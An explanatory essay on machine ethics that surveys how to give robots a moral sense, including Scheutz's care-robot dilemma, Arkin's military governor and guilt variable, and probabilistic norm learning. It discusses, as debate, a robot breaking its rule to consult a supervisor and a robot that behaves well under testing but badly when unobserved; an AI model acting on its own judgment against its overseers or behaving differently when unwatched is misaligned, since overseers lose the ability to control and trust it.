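# Engineering a moral sense into robots, and the risk that it learns bad norms

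## What a moral sense in a robot would be

Machine ethics is a young field in which roboticists, philosophers and psychologists try to build machines whose own choices follow moral standards. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, counted 41 academic works on robots and ethics from before 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009 and 170 from 2010 to 2014. The article opens with a cancer patient begging a robot nurse for more morphine when the doctor who would have to approve it is not available.

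The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz works through a similar case in more detail in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. A robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It prepares meals, makes sure the patient takes the right medicine and tries to keep the patient's pain low, but it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug. One morning, after a bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help the patient find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for a painkiller. According to the robot's records, the drug would do no harm. The robot tries several times to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule about consulting or let the patient suffer needlessly.

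Scheutz tries a series of repairs to the robot's decision rules to help it choose well. The first is a list of forbidden actions that the robot checks before it acts. If giving unapproved medication is on the list, the robot stands idle while the patient suffers. The designer can forbid idleness too, but then the robot may have no permitted option. It could fall back on its utility function, the numerical score by which it ranks outcomes, but this helps only if the scores already reflect how grave each wrong is. If the designer adds penalties for moral wrongs to the scores, somebody has to decide how to weigh them against ordinary considerations such as energy use. Scheutz imagines a robot that could carry a severely wounded person to hospital but instead calls for help and waits, because carrying the person would take too much energy.

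Scheutz concludes that the robot must recognise when a situation is morally charged, represent obligations and norms explicitly, and weigh them when every option breaks one. He suggests that a human carer in the same situation would go by how bad the pain was, by empathy, and by whether she could justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. He probably goes too far when he calls rule-based and utility-based methods doomed in such cases, since human carers also lack exact figures and manage with rough ones, but this objection doesn't undermine his list of what the robot lacks.

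Obeying a doctor is no substitute for a moral sense. Medical Xpress' *Can robots have morals?* (2022) covered a set of experiments about a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate a patient by force. Participants accepted this less readily from a robot nurse than from a human one, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's refusal. The pattern held when the researchers varied how competent the nurse was, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the supervisor was a human doctor or an AI called Walter.

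### The old term and the working definition

The phrase "moral sense" is three centuries old. Francis Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry Concerning Moral Good and Evil*, used it for a power of perception. He held that people who see a generous act take pleasure in it and love the person who did it, whether or not they choose to and without thinking of any benefit to themselves. David Hume, in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, likewise held that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

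In a robot, a moral sense means only a working capacity to tell right from wrong in particular situations and act accordingly. This definition keeps Hutcheson's idea of a response to the case at hand that does not depend on self-interest, but it leaves out feeling and assumes nothing about consciousness. *Artificial morality* (2005) sets a similar goal for the field of creating artificial agents that act "as if they are moral agents".

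In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James H. Moor uses an analogy with chess to argue that a robot could have a moral sense without awareness. A chess program has no consciousness but plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. People disagree about ethics but not about what counts as checkmate, which weakens the analogy. Moor recognizes this, so he would judge a robot more by how well it can justify its decisions than by whether they match human ones. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz also separate moral competence from metaphysical questions about agency, and they don't require a robot to have metaphysically free will or to feel empathy.

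### Kinds of norm

For a carer, knowing right from wrong in a sickroom includes knowing what the people there expect of one another. A social norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to demand that they follow it too. One example is how close to stand to someone during a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts such rules with brushing one's teeth. Nearly everyone does that, but they would do it whatever their neighbours did, so it is only a shared habit.

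Because a norm rests on expectations, it can differ from what people do and even from what they privately think. The encyclopedia entry describes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's work among the Ik, a people suffering from famine. Hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share a catch. An observer would have seen very little sharing, even though the norm of sharing was the reason they hunted alone. In another study, every landlord whom researchers interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. A restrictive norm can survive this way after most people have stopped believing in it. Many norms are also harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities.

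Psychologists call what people commonly do a descriptive norm, and what they think people should do an injunctive norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital garage and find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers alternately littered and cleared the garage floor every two hours. When the floor was littered, 41% of drivers threw the handbill on it, compared with 11% when it was clean. Society disapproved of littering in both cases, and only the visible evidence of what others did had changed.

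The gap widened when the researchers' accomplice dropped a handbill in front of the driver, drawing attention to the floor. In that case, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. There is only thin evidence for Cialdini and his colleagues' suspicion that a single piece of litter might make people tidier by drawing attention to how clean the place otherwise was. On a path in an amusement park, littering fell from 18% to 10% when one handbill lay there, a difference too small to rule out chance. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a 2021 replication in which even one piece could encourage littering, though the main contrast between dirty and clean surroundings held up. A robot that learned its standards only from what people do would learn in the dirty garage that handbills should go on the floor.

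People also think a moral norm binds whatever the local practice is, whereas a convention binds only because the group has adopted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how the psychologist Elliot Turiel turned this difference into a test for children. The experimenter tells a short story about one child pushing another off a swing, or about a child who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether the act was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country.

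Most children can tell the two kinds of case apart by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They say pushing is wrong even if the head teacher allows it, because it causes harm. But they accept wearing pyjamas, chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name once somebody in authority changes the rule. These results contradicted Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who had thought that small children treat all rules as commands from adults.

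Researchers disagree about how widely the distinction holds. Turiel had drawn the boundary of morality at harm, injustice and violations of rights. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat many acts as moral matters even though they involve none of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), some theorists go further and consider the practice of classing certain norms as moral a fairly recent and local invention. An engineer who gave a robot Turiel's boundary would therefore be taking a side in this dispute.

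Even where the test works, it shows only which rules a person regards as moral, not whether the person is right about them. This limit matters a good deal for robots. "Moral" may mean the opposite of "non-moral" or the opposite of "immoral", and the encyclopedia entry notes that researchers have sometimes confused the two meanings. A person who is fully convinced that a cruel rule is moral can answer every one of Turiel's questions in the way that marks it as moral, and still be wrong.

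Moral and conventional norms overlap in the sickroom. The duty to consult a supervisor resembles a convention, since the clinic made it and could change it. But it exists to protect patients from wrong doses, so a robot that treated it as a mere convention and broke it freely would eventually hurt someone.

### Four kinds of ethical machine

Moor sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of child riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like the cockpit device that warns a pilot who is flying too near the ground. Vices can be built in too, as in Moor's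 example of a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor classes Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as explicit agents because they consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm. Moor thinks the laws would work badly. A robot assistant that took the first one seriously might obstruct most of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor advises engineers to aim for explicit agents, since he thinks implicit ones are not enough and full ones are too far off.

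Robots in ordinary use have mostly been implicit agents. Scheutz, in about 2014, put the robots then deployed in that class and illustrated its limits with a robot vacuum cleaner. A cat jumps onto the stationary machine, the machine starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains a leg. The cleaner has precautions against collisions but cannot detect that it has hurt an animal, so it cannot learn from the accident. In 2009, Moor called sophisticated explicit agents futuristic, but researchers have since worked towards them. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Catrin Misselhorn, 2019), for example, describes a module meant to let a care robot make ethical decisions.

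Robots that take their plans from a foundation model fit the scheme awkwardly. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a great deal of text, images or video and then adapt to many tasks. Such a model can produce arguments for both sides of the painkiller case, although no engineer wrote a moral principle into it. Moor allowed for this when he said that a machine might acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural network. His standard is whether a machine can justify its decisions as persuasively as good human decision-makers can, and some of these robots might meet it in a narrow setting and so pass as explicit agents. But a system can produce an excellent justification that played no part in producing the action that affects the patient.

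### Three ways to build one, and two claims about the result

Wendell Wallach argues in *The Conscience Of The Machine* that designers can build the right responses into a machine as long as they can predict every situation it will meet. Once they cannot, the machine needs explicit moral reasoning so that it can take moral considerations into account itself when it selects an action.

Engineers have three broad ways to give a robot a moral sense. In top-down design, they write moral rules or principles into the machine. In bottom-up design, the machine learns moral dispositions from examples. Hybrid design combines the two. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) treats Aristotle's virtues as a hybrid, since a designer can describe a virtue such as patience explicitly and the machine can still acquire it through practice.

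Learning appeals to many roboticists because there are so many norms. Malle speculates that people know more norms than words in their native language. He calls the task of designing robots that understand and follow human norms "daunting, but not impossible". This is the first of two disputed claims, that a moral sense is mainly an engineering problem. The second is that a robot's conduct is only as good as the norms it absorbs. Malle's article also supplies the premise for this second claim. He says a robot should learn the norms of its community, which is the same answer people implicitly give for a newborn child.

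Both claims can be true, because the first concerns whether engineers can build a machine that acquires norms and applies them competently, and the second concerns which norms it acquires. Suppose the night staff of a care home habitually ignore complaints of pain from residents they find difficult, and think they are right to do so. A robot learns the staff's norms perfectly. When one of these residents asks for help, it recognises that the plea is a moral matter, weighs its norms, gives the reasons the staff would give, and withholds the painkiller. The engineers have achieved everything they set out to do, but the resident is still in pain. The claims would conflict only if the first meant that successful learning guarantees good conduct, or if the second meant that no engineer could build a machine able to notice that the staff are wrong.

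The worry that a moral sense could approve of the wrong things is older than robots. Hutcheson observed that a man who changes sides for gain makes peace with himself by "gradually warping into the moral Principles of his new Party". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* recounts a deeper objection from Hutcheson's contemporary John Balguy, that if virtue depends on instincts, those instincts could have been different, or even the reverse of what they are. Hutcheson could reply that a benevolent God had rooted the moral sense in human nature and would never have made people approve of cruelty. A robot has no such guarantee, because its engineers and teachers determine what it will approve of.

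## The case that machine morality is an engineering problem

Many researchers in machine ethics think engineers can give a robot a moral sense without first settling what morality is or whether a machine could have a mind. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Robots will face moral choices that come too fast and vary too much for people to supervise.
2. What matters for safety is that robots act as moral agents would.
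3. Researchers can list the capacities this takes, and engineers can build them.
4. Only trying will show whether a machine can have these capacities. Nobody can settle the question by argument in advance.

If all four claims are true, giving a robot a moral sense is mainly a job for engineers, with some help from philosophers and psychologists. Critics have challenged each claim, with mixed success.

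### Choices that outrun supervision

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked in *Why Machine Ethics?* what a driverless train, of the kind already common at airports, should do if it went out of control with five workers on one track and a child on the other. They expected such dilemmas to become more likely as rail networks grew more complex. The train would have only a split second to respond, and its designers could not work out every answer beforehand. Hundreds of engineers contribute to such a machine, often at different companies, and each team builds its own module, so perhaps nobody understands how the whole machine will react to a new mix of inputs.

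Allen experienced a mild version of the problem on a drive from Texas to California. He first used one of his credit cards near the Pacific coast, and the card company's computer flagged his account because the purchase was almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no earlier purchases along the way. Allen called the company and explained, and a human agent removed the flag. He and his co-authors ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

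Wallach and Allen took the argument further in their book *Moral Machines* (2009), which the philosopher Don Howard summarizes in his Big Questions Online essay *Can Machines Become Moral?*. In his summary, robots deal with people more often and make decisions faster until no human can usefully intervene, and engineers then have to build some moral competence into the machine itself. Howard gives the example of a robot that might soon help his ninety-year-old mother into the bath. It would have to protect her while respecting her privacy and her say over her own body.

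Against this, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, point out that a machine can be used where people make life-and-death decisions without making any itself. An AI called Corti listens to emergency calls for patterns of speech and breathing associated with heart attacks, but the operator decides what to do. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics either. They also think Scheutz's standard is too broad. He holds that almost any everyday situation can become a moral one if a robot's action or inaction might hurt somebody, and by that standard even a kettle needs moral reasoning. They would deal with unpredictable machines by limiting where people use them. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but this did no harm because it only played Go.

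In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they deny that this is true of every machine. A self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency has no time to consult anybody. Robbins has since proposed "enveloping" such machines, which means putting them in a closed space that nothing unexpected can enter, as a dishwasher does with dishes. Cars would need special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that everyone outside the zones would still face human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that an animal could still get into the zones.

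The premise therefore holds for some robots, but not for many others. It may not hold for Scheutz's painkiller case, since a second line to the supervisor would have removed most of the robot's dilemma. The bath is a better example, because no hospital will keep a supervisor on call for every time an old woman changes her mind about undressing.

### Acting as a moral agent would

*Artificial morality* sets the goal of building machines that act as if they were moral agents, and puts off the question of whether such machines would really be moral. Allen and colleagues disagree about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they don't think engineers need to wait for an answer. A robot that hurts somebody out of ignorance may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but the person is still hurt. To do less harm, a robot has to recognise which of its actions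 could harm people and choose accordingly.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this is only safety, described in grander terms. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody suggested using moral reasoning to prevent such dangers until machine ethicists did. They add that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them, which may help manufacturers sell it.

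According to Formosa and Ryan, safety alone is not enough to guide a robot in three kinds of situation. First, a robot that only avoids causing harm would not pull someone out of a river. Second, a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. Third, safety can conflict with another value, as when a competent patient refuses to take her tablets. A robot built only for safety would always insist that she take them. EthEl, a system that Michael and Susan Anderson developed to remind patients to take their medicine, instead weighs the possible harm against the patient's right to decide.

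Formosa and Ryan have the stronger argument in this exchange, but one of their own examples shows how little "acting morally" may require. They describe a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number in order to maximise happiness. They call the car simplistic but still count it as an explicit ethical agent, in Moor's term. Any competent programmer could write such a rule, but deciding whether it is the right rule is much harder, and programming skill does not help with that.

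### Five elements of moral competence

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, describes how Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A machine low on both has operational morality, since any moral quality in its behaviour comes from its designers and users. A machine higher on the scales has functional morality, the ability to assess a moral challenge and respond to it. Wallach and Allen saw no technology that could produce full moral agency and left open whether any ever would.

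Malle and Scheutz break a robot's moral competence into five components: norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment, moral action and moral communication.

A person's norms form a network that shifts with the situation. People recognise a situation from cues such as the room, the time of day, and whether they are talking to a boss or a friend, and these cues activate a set of norms. The network includes concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, broader principles, such as politeness to the elderly, and the abstract values those principles serve, such as respect. Their order of importance changes with the setting. A robot would need to know which norms apply, learn new ones and rearrange them. Malle and Scheutz thought that AI could already do this in a limited setting such as home care for the elderly.

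The vocabulary includes words such as "honesty", "thief" and "forgiveness", which let a robot represent norms, name violations and respond to them. To judge behavior, the robot first has to notice that something breaks a norm, then work out how much blame a person deserves based on what they caused, intended and could have done instead. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did it on purpose. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt points to theft, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room points to an accident. A robot would have to adjust its judgment in the same way.

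Moral action takes more than noticing violations, since young children notice many of them and still have trouble fitting norms into their own plans. A robot has to compare its options, weigh values and probabilities, and revise its choice when it learns something new. It also has to take blame into account the next time it acts, or there would be no point in blaming it. Moral communication requires it to criticise others and to justify or apologise for its own actions. A robot that remarked coldly that a man deserved a lot of blame for hitting a child could upset people, who expect one another to show some outrage.

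Sharkey finds this account useful but points out that it analyses what moral competence requires, and that no artificial system had come close to it. Another difficulty is that Malle and Scheutz set out what people expect of one another, then ask what would convince people that a robot meets those expectations. A robot could convince people by apologising well and still keep making the same mistake.

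### A governor and a guilt variable

Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, believes that military robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can take risks that a soldier would not, and it can combine information from several sources faster. Arkin wrote software that includes a governor, which checks an action before the robot carries it out, and an adaptor, which responds to what happens afterwards.

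Suppose the robot's control system proposes firing a missile at a truck. On Sharkey's account, the governor then does the following:

1. It compares the proposal with stored constraints, which represent the international laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. If the action breaks one, the governor blocks it.
2. It also blocks the action if the rules do not positively call for it.
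3. It consults a table of how much collateral damage is acceptable, given the military necessity of hitting the target, and checks the likely damage against that limit.
4. If the action passes every check, the robot may fire.

The adaptor acts after a weapon has been used. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, present a prototype that uses a variable they call guilt to change the robot's behaviour during a mission. Barker explains in *Robotic Guilt*, a blog post based on a New York Times report, that the program compares the damage it predicted with the damage the weapon did. If a missile hits the truck and also destroys a house that the program predicted would survive, guilt rises. Once guilt reaches a threshold, the robot stops using the weapon. Formosa and Ryan note that the adaptor can only tighten the constraints, so it can make the robot more cautious but never more aggressive.

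Arkin tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab, where it limited collateral damage according to levels of military necessity that the military had set. Sharkey calls these simulations quite constrained. She also reports that the philosopher Andreas Matthias finds many of the rules the governor relies on unclear. One rule of engagement for Kosovo allowed soldiers to open fire on someone who was about to endanger life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply that rule, a program would have to determine what a stranger intends. Matthias would also call the governor an adviser, because the military can override it.

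The guilt variable responds only to harm the system did not expect. If the system expects a strike to kill ten bystanders and the strike kills ten, guilt does not rise, though a human soldier might well feel worse about deaths she had foreseen. The variable can correct a robot's wrong forecasts, but it cannot correct limits that are too permissive, because those limits come from a table supplied by the military.

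The adaptor's inventors believed their methods would carry over to other fields, including care of the elderly. Ten years later, *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described the motivation and approach of a three-year project, then still under way, on how a robot could reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give.

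### Emotions built from learned values

Arkin's guilt variable adjusts rules that people wrote. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, want a robot to form its values from its own experience instead. In their recurring example, a robot watches one agent hit another and the victim cries out. The robot should respond with something like anger or compassion, work out who was responsible, and step in.

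The design starts with the robot's body. The robot has essential variables to regulate, along with simulated hormones, so that some things are good or bad for the robot itself. On top of this, it represents each emotion as four numbers. Hope and fear measure how strongly it expects something good or something bad. Frustration follows when an expected good does not arrive, and relief follows when an expected harm does not. One formula combines them:

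value = hope + relief − fear − frustration

After an event, the robot's new emotional value equals the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. In an invented example, a robot that expects a scolding worth −4 but gets one worth −1 ends up at +3, which is relief. A robot that expects praise worth 5 but gets praise worth 2 ends up at −3. Pride and shame also fit this scheme because pride is the expectation of praise or admiration and shame is the expectation of scorn.

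These values shape behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to prefer actions that have led to good results. The robot estimates how good each action is in each situation and usually picks the one it rates highest. It can also learn by watching someone else hit the victim. When the victim cries out, the robot lowers its estimate for hitting, just as if it had done the hitting itself.

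Several other abilities build on this. The robot works out who caused what from how things move, since people readily see even simple moving shapes as chasing or pushing one another. It stores pairs of actions and outcomes, so it can start from a desired outcome and find an action that should produce it. It also infers what others are trying to do by working out which goal would explain their movements. If someone keeps moving towards an object, the robot can conclude that they probably want it and help them reach it.

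Balkenius and colleagues point to existing methods for many parts of their proposed robot, such as reading facial expressions, but they report no robot that combines them. They admit that their robot would struggle to learn why a community might think it terrible to raise a flag upside down, because the offence depends on symbols and the robot has no language. It could also miss more ordinary harms. If a carer gives a patient slightly too much painkiller every night, the robot would see that the patient looks relieved and learn that the carer is doing good.

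### What trying can settle

Howard thinks the way to find out whether machines can have such capacities is to let engineers try to build them, with help from moral philosophers. In the 1830s, Auguste Comte declared that science could never reveal the chemical make-up of the sun, just as scientists were developing the methods that revealed it. Howard expects confident claims about what computers will never do to be proved wrong too.

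He applies this to John Searle's "Chinese room", a well-known argument against machine understanding. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, so well that native speakers think he understands the language. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise give all the right answers and understand nothing. Howard replies that people don't understand their own consciousness, so they can't rule out that it consists in this kind of competence. He adds that Searle assumes a machine that follows rules, whereas recent successes such as AlphaGo use neural networks, which learn from examples. The point about neural networks is weak because, in principle, the person in the room could do a network's arithmetic by hand and still know no Chinese.

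The comparison with Comte also has a limit. Everybody agreed on what it would mean to know what the sun is made of, so they could recognise success. Engineers can likewise test whether a robot notices when somebody is in pain, or applies the right norm in a hospital and a different one in an office. But two people can watch the same robot pass every test and still disagree about whether it understands anything. More research will not settle their dispute unless they first agree on what understanding is.

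Sharkey has more practical doubts about learning by trial. Developers are likely to choose tests that show off their machines' strengths. Some experiments are also reckless and unnecessary, such as leaving children with a robot nanny for long periods to confirm that they develop attachment problems.

Sharkey also reviews what these attempts had produced by 2017, and finds it disappointing. One of her examples is MedEthEx, another of the Andersons' systems, which deals with a single dilemma. A patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try to change the patient's mind. The system generalised from cases that people had already judged, and arrived at the rule that the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of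 benefit. The Andersons put EthEl, a related system for medicine reminders, on a small Nao robot, which decides whether to remind a patient again and whether to report a refusal. Sharkey would call this work patient reminders rather than ethics. She is no more impressed by Alan Winfield's robots, which kept other robots from driving into a hole.

Formosa and Ryan are more hopeful about the same record. Nobody could write down how to play Go like an expert, but programs learned to do it anyway, and morality may be similar. They also note the Andersons' claim that nobody had stated MedEthEx's rule before, although it was implicit in the experts' judgments. If the Andersons are right, the machine made a small contribution to medical ethics.

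Sharkey's survey is now old, and foundation models can discuss far more situations than any system she examined, so that kind of narrowness is no longer a strong objection to the engineering view. Her other question, whether a robot could grasp a live social situation from its sensor data, still matters. A robot that can discuss medical refusals well in general may still be unable to tell whether the woman in front of it is refusing her tablets or just hasn't heard the question.

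### What might still be missing

Some philosophers think a machine could pass every practical test and still lack something essential. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will most likely live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage interest, and considers Brian sensible but Adam's thinking shallower than it should be.

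Sparrow explains the difference with ideas from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Unlike a sum, which is the same whoever does it, a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it, and any remorse will be about what that person did. Moral advice also depends on who gives it. Words that would be banal on a tea towel may be worth hearing from someone who has faced a similar choice. Sparrow calls this moral authority, and he thinks machines lack it because they have no lives to give their words weight. He also thinks machines could not feel remorse, because it would make no sense to say that guilt had blighted a machine's life or that forgiveness had transformed it.

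This is a good argument against Adam's app, but it is much weaker against a care robot, whose job is to act rather than advise. Sparrow accepts that machines will act in morally charged situations and that their choices can have better or worse consequences, and the engineering view depends on little else. The patient in pain needs the right dose more than she needs a robot capable of remorse. Where remorse improves conduct by making people more careful next time, Formosa and Ryan suggest that a functional equivalent, such as Arkin's guilt variable, could have the same effect without any feeling.

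Sparrow's argument about responsibility is stronger. If a machine can't be held responsible for what it does, its designers or users must be, and he thinks that when the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use the machine. Formosa and Ryan see this as a practical problem that laws can solve. A government could make the manufacturers or owners of self-driving cars legally responsible for them, or require all their users to pay into an insurance scheme. People already hold dog owners responsible for animals they can't fully control. But Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that an insurance payment won't satisfy everyone who wants a particular person punished.

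In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) defend the widespread moral aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. They deny that a person can reach the right answer to a moral question just by following a computational procedure. They also hold that it matters whether an agent acts for the right reasons. Most people would find a soldier who kills because he enjoys it repugnant, even if he kills only lawful targets and acts exactly as a decent soldier would. On this view, a robot has neither bad motives nor good ones. Purves and his colleagues hope that their objections apply only to weapons, not to autonomous machines in general.

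A robot's reasons for acting matter even if defenders of the engineering view promised only safe conduct and not admirable motives, because reasons help to predict conduct. The soldier who enjoys killing behaves well while the law and his superiors are watching, but he can't be trusted when they are not. A robot might likewise behave well in every test for a reason that has nothing to do with people's welfare, and then behave badly in a situation nobody tested. The first premise of the engineering case is that robots will meet situations too varied for anyone to foresee. If so, watching a robot is not enough to show that it will act as a moral agent would. Engineers also need to know what produces its behaviour.

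Howard considers a similar worry, that nobody can see inside robots that learn or predict what they will do. He answers that people are no different, since they mostly act from habit and find reasons afterwards when asked. That is a fair description of people, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that most people can assume a random stranger will not set out to hurt them. That assumption rests on long experience of human beings, and nobody has comparable experience of a new kind of machine.

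### Where the norms come from

Even if engineers solve all these problems and build a robot that notices moral situations, weighs its norms and acts on them for the right reasons, somebody still has to decide what the norms are. Allen and colleagues observe that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification, and they leave open which values a machine should have.

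Each design takes its norms from outside engineering. Arkin's governor enforces laws that states have agreed on, and the military decides how much collateral damage is acceptable. Malle and Scheutz's robot follows the norms of its community. Formosa and Ryan think there is enough moral agreement to start from, since every plausible ethical theory forbids killing for fun, and doctors and soldiers already have broadly accepted principles. They leave it to further debate whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings. But Sparrow complains that engineers often treat ethics as whatever most people believe, and he cites slavery to show that most people can be wrong. Howard uses the same example to suggest that machines might one day teach people something about morality.

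The question is most pressing for a robot that learns everything from experience. Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot's morality will depend on where it grows up, and they wonder how good a model humans will be. They would still call the robot moral, because it would act consistently with its own appraisals. But it learns those appraisals from the reactions it sees. If it grew up with a family that laughed when they hit the dog, and the dog no longer yelped, it would learn that hitting the dog was good.

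## How robots can learn norms from the people around them

Engineers probably can't program all of a robot's norms themselves, even though doing so could keep it from learning that it is good to hit the dog. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, points out that people may have too many norms to program in advance, and that norms can differ between cultures and change over time.

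Norms also depend on the setting. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, recruited 100 people online and showed each person four pictures of everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a boardroom and a jogging path. They asked some participants what one is allowed to do in each scene, others what one is not allowed to do, and the rest what one is supposed to do. Participants had 60 seconds per picture to type whatever came to mind. For the library, 84% of those asked what is allowed mentioned reading and 32% mentioned using computers.

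The researchers then took the seven actions that people mentioned most often for each scene. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* that 95% of the top prescribed actions and 84% of the top permitted actions came up for only one scene.

In a second study, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene, including that scene's own seven top actions and seven from other scenes. People who judged permissions for the library approved 99% of its own actions but only 43% of those from other scenes, which included eating (from the beach) and running (from the jogging path). Across all eight scenes, people who judged permissions approved 97% of each scene's own actions and 66% of those from other scenes.

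The first study therefore probably makes norms look more local than they are. People accepted most of the imported actions when asked about them, even though other actions had come to mind first. The researchers also counted "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions, which hides some of the overlap. But people rejected a third of the imported actions, and they would object to a robot that ran through the library because people run on jogging paths.

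### What a learner has to go on

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) sort the evidence for a norm into four kinds: explicit instruction, how people behave, the good and bad consequences of that behaviour for them and others, and whether anyone approves or disapproves.

What people say and what they do are both incomplete evidence of norms. People seldom state norms aloud or put them on signs. Behaviour reveals little about prohibitions, because someone who obeys one usually does nothing that an observer could notice. Behaviour also reflects desires as well as norms. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. The clue is that people who queue give up something they want, which is to be served at once.

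Approval is scarce too, since people don't get praised for standing in line. Disapproval reveals more about norms, but people express it less often in a society where most people follow them. Malle and colleagues point out that one would want to raise a robot in that kind of society.

### A norm with two numbers attached

Sarathy and colleagues represent a norm as a context, an action and a deontic operator, which marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. They attach an interval to each norm to show how well the evidence supports it. For example, "In the library, reading is permitted" might have the interval [0.8, 0.95].

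The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. Ordinary probability divides all the weight between yes and no, but this theory lets some of it stay undecided. Suppose a robot puts a weight of 0.5 on "talking is permitted here" and 0.2 on "talking is not permitted here", and leaves 0.3 undecided. Its belief that talking is permitted is 0.5, the weight that supports the claim. The plausibility of the claim is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, all the weight that does not contradict it. The interval runs from the belief to the plausibility, so it is [0.5, 0.8].

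A robot that knows nothing about a norm assigns it the interval [0, 1]. After watching hundreds of people and finding them evenly split, it assigns an interval close to [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability of 0.5 could describe both cases, so it would not show whether the robot had learned anything.

Each new piece of evidence moves both ends of the interval:

new belief = p1 × old belief + p2 × belief given the new evidence

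new plausibility = p1 × old plausibility + p2 × plausibility given the new evidence

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1. A large p1 makes the robot stick to what it has already learned, and a large p2 makes it quick to change. A source that clearly endorses the norm contributes 1 to both lines, and one that clearly rejects it contributes 0.

A robot entering a library for the first time, with p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2, might need to determine whether talking is permitted.

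| What the robot observes | Counts as | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0 | 1 |
| A visitor chats at the checkout desk | yes | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A sign forbids talking | no | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Two students talk between the shelves | yes | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| A librarian says that talking isn't allowed | no | 0.26 | 0.67 |

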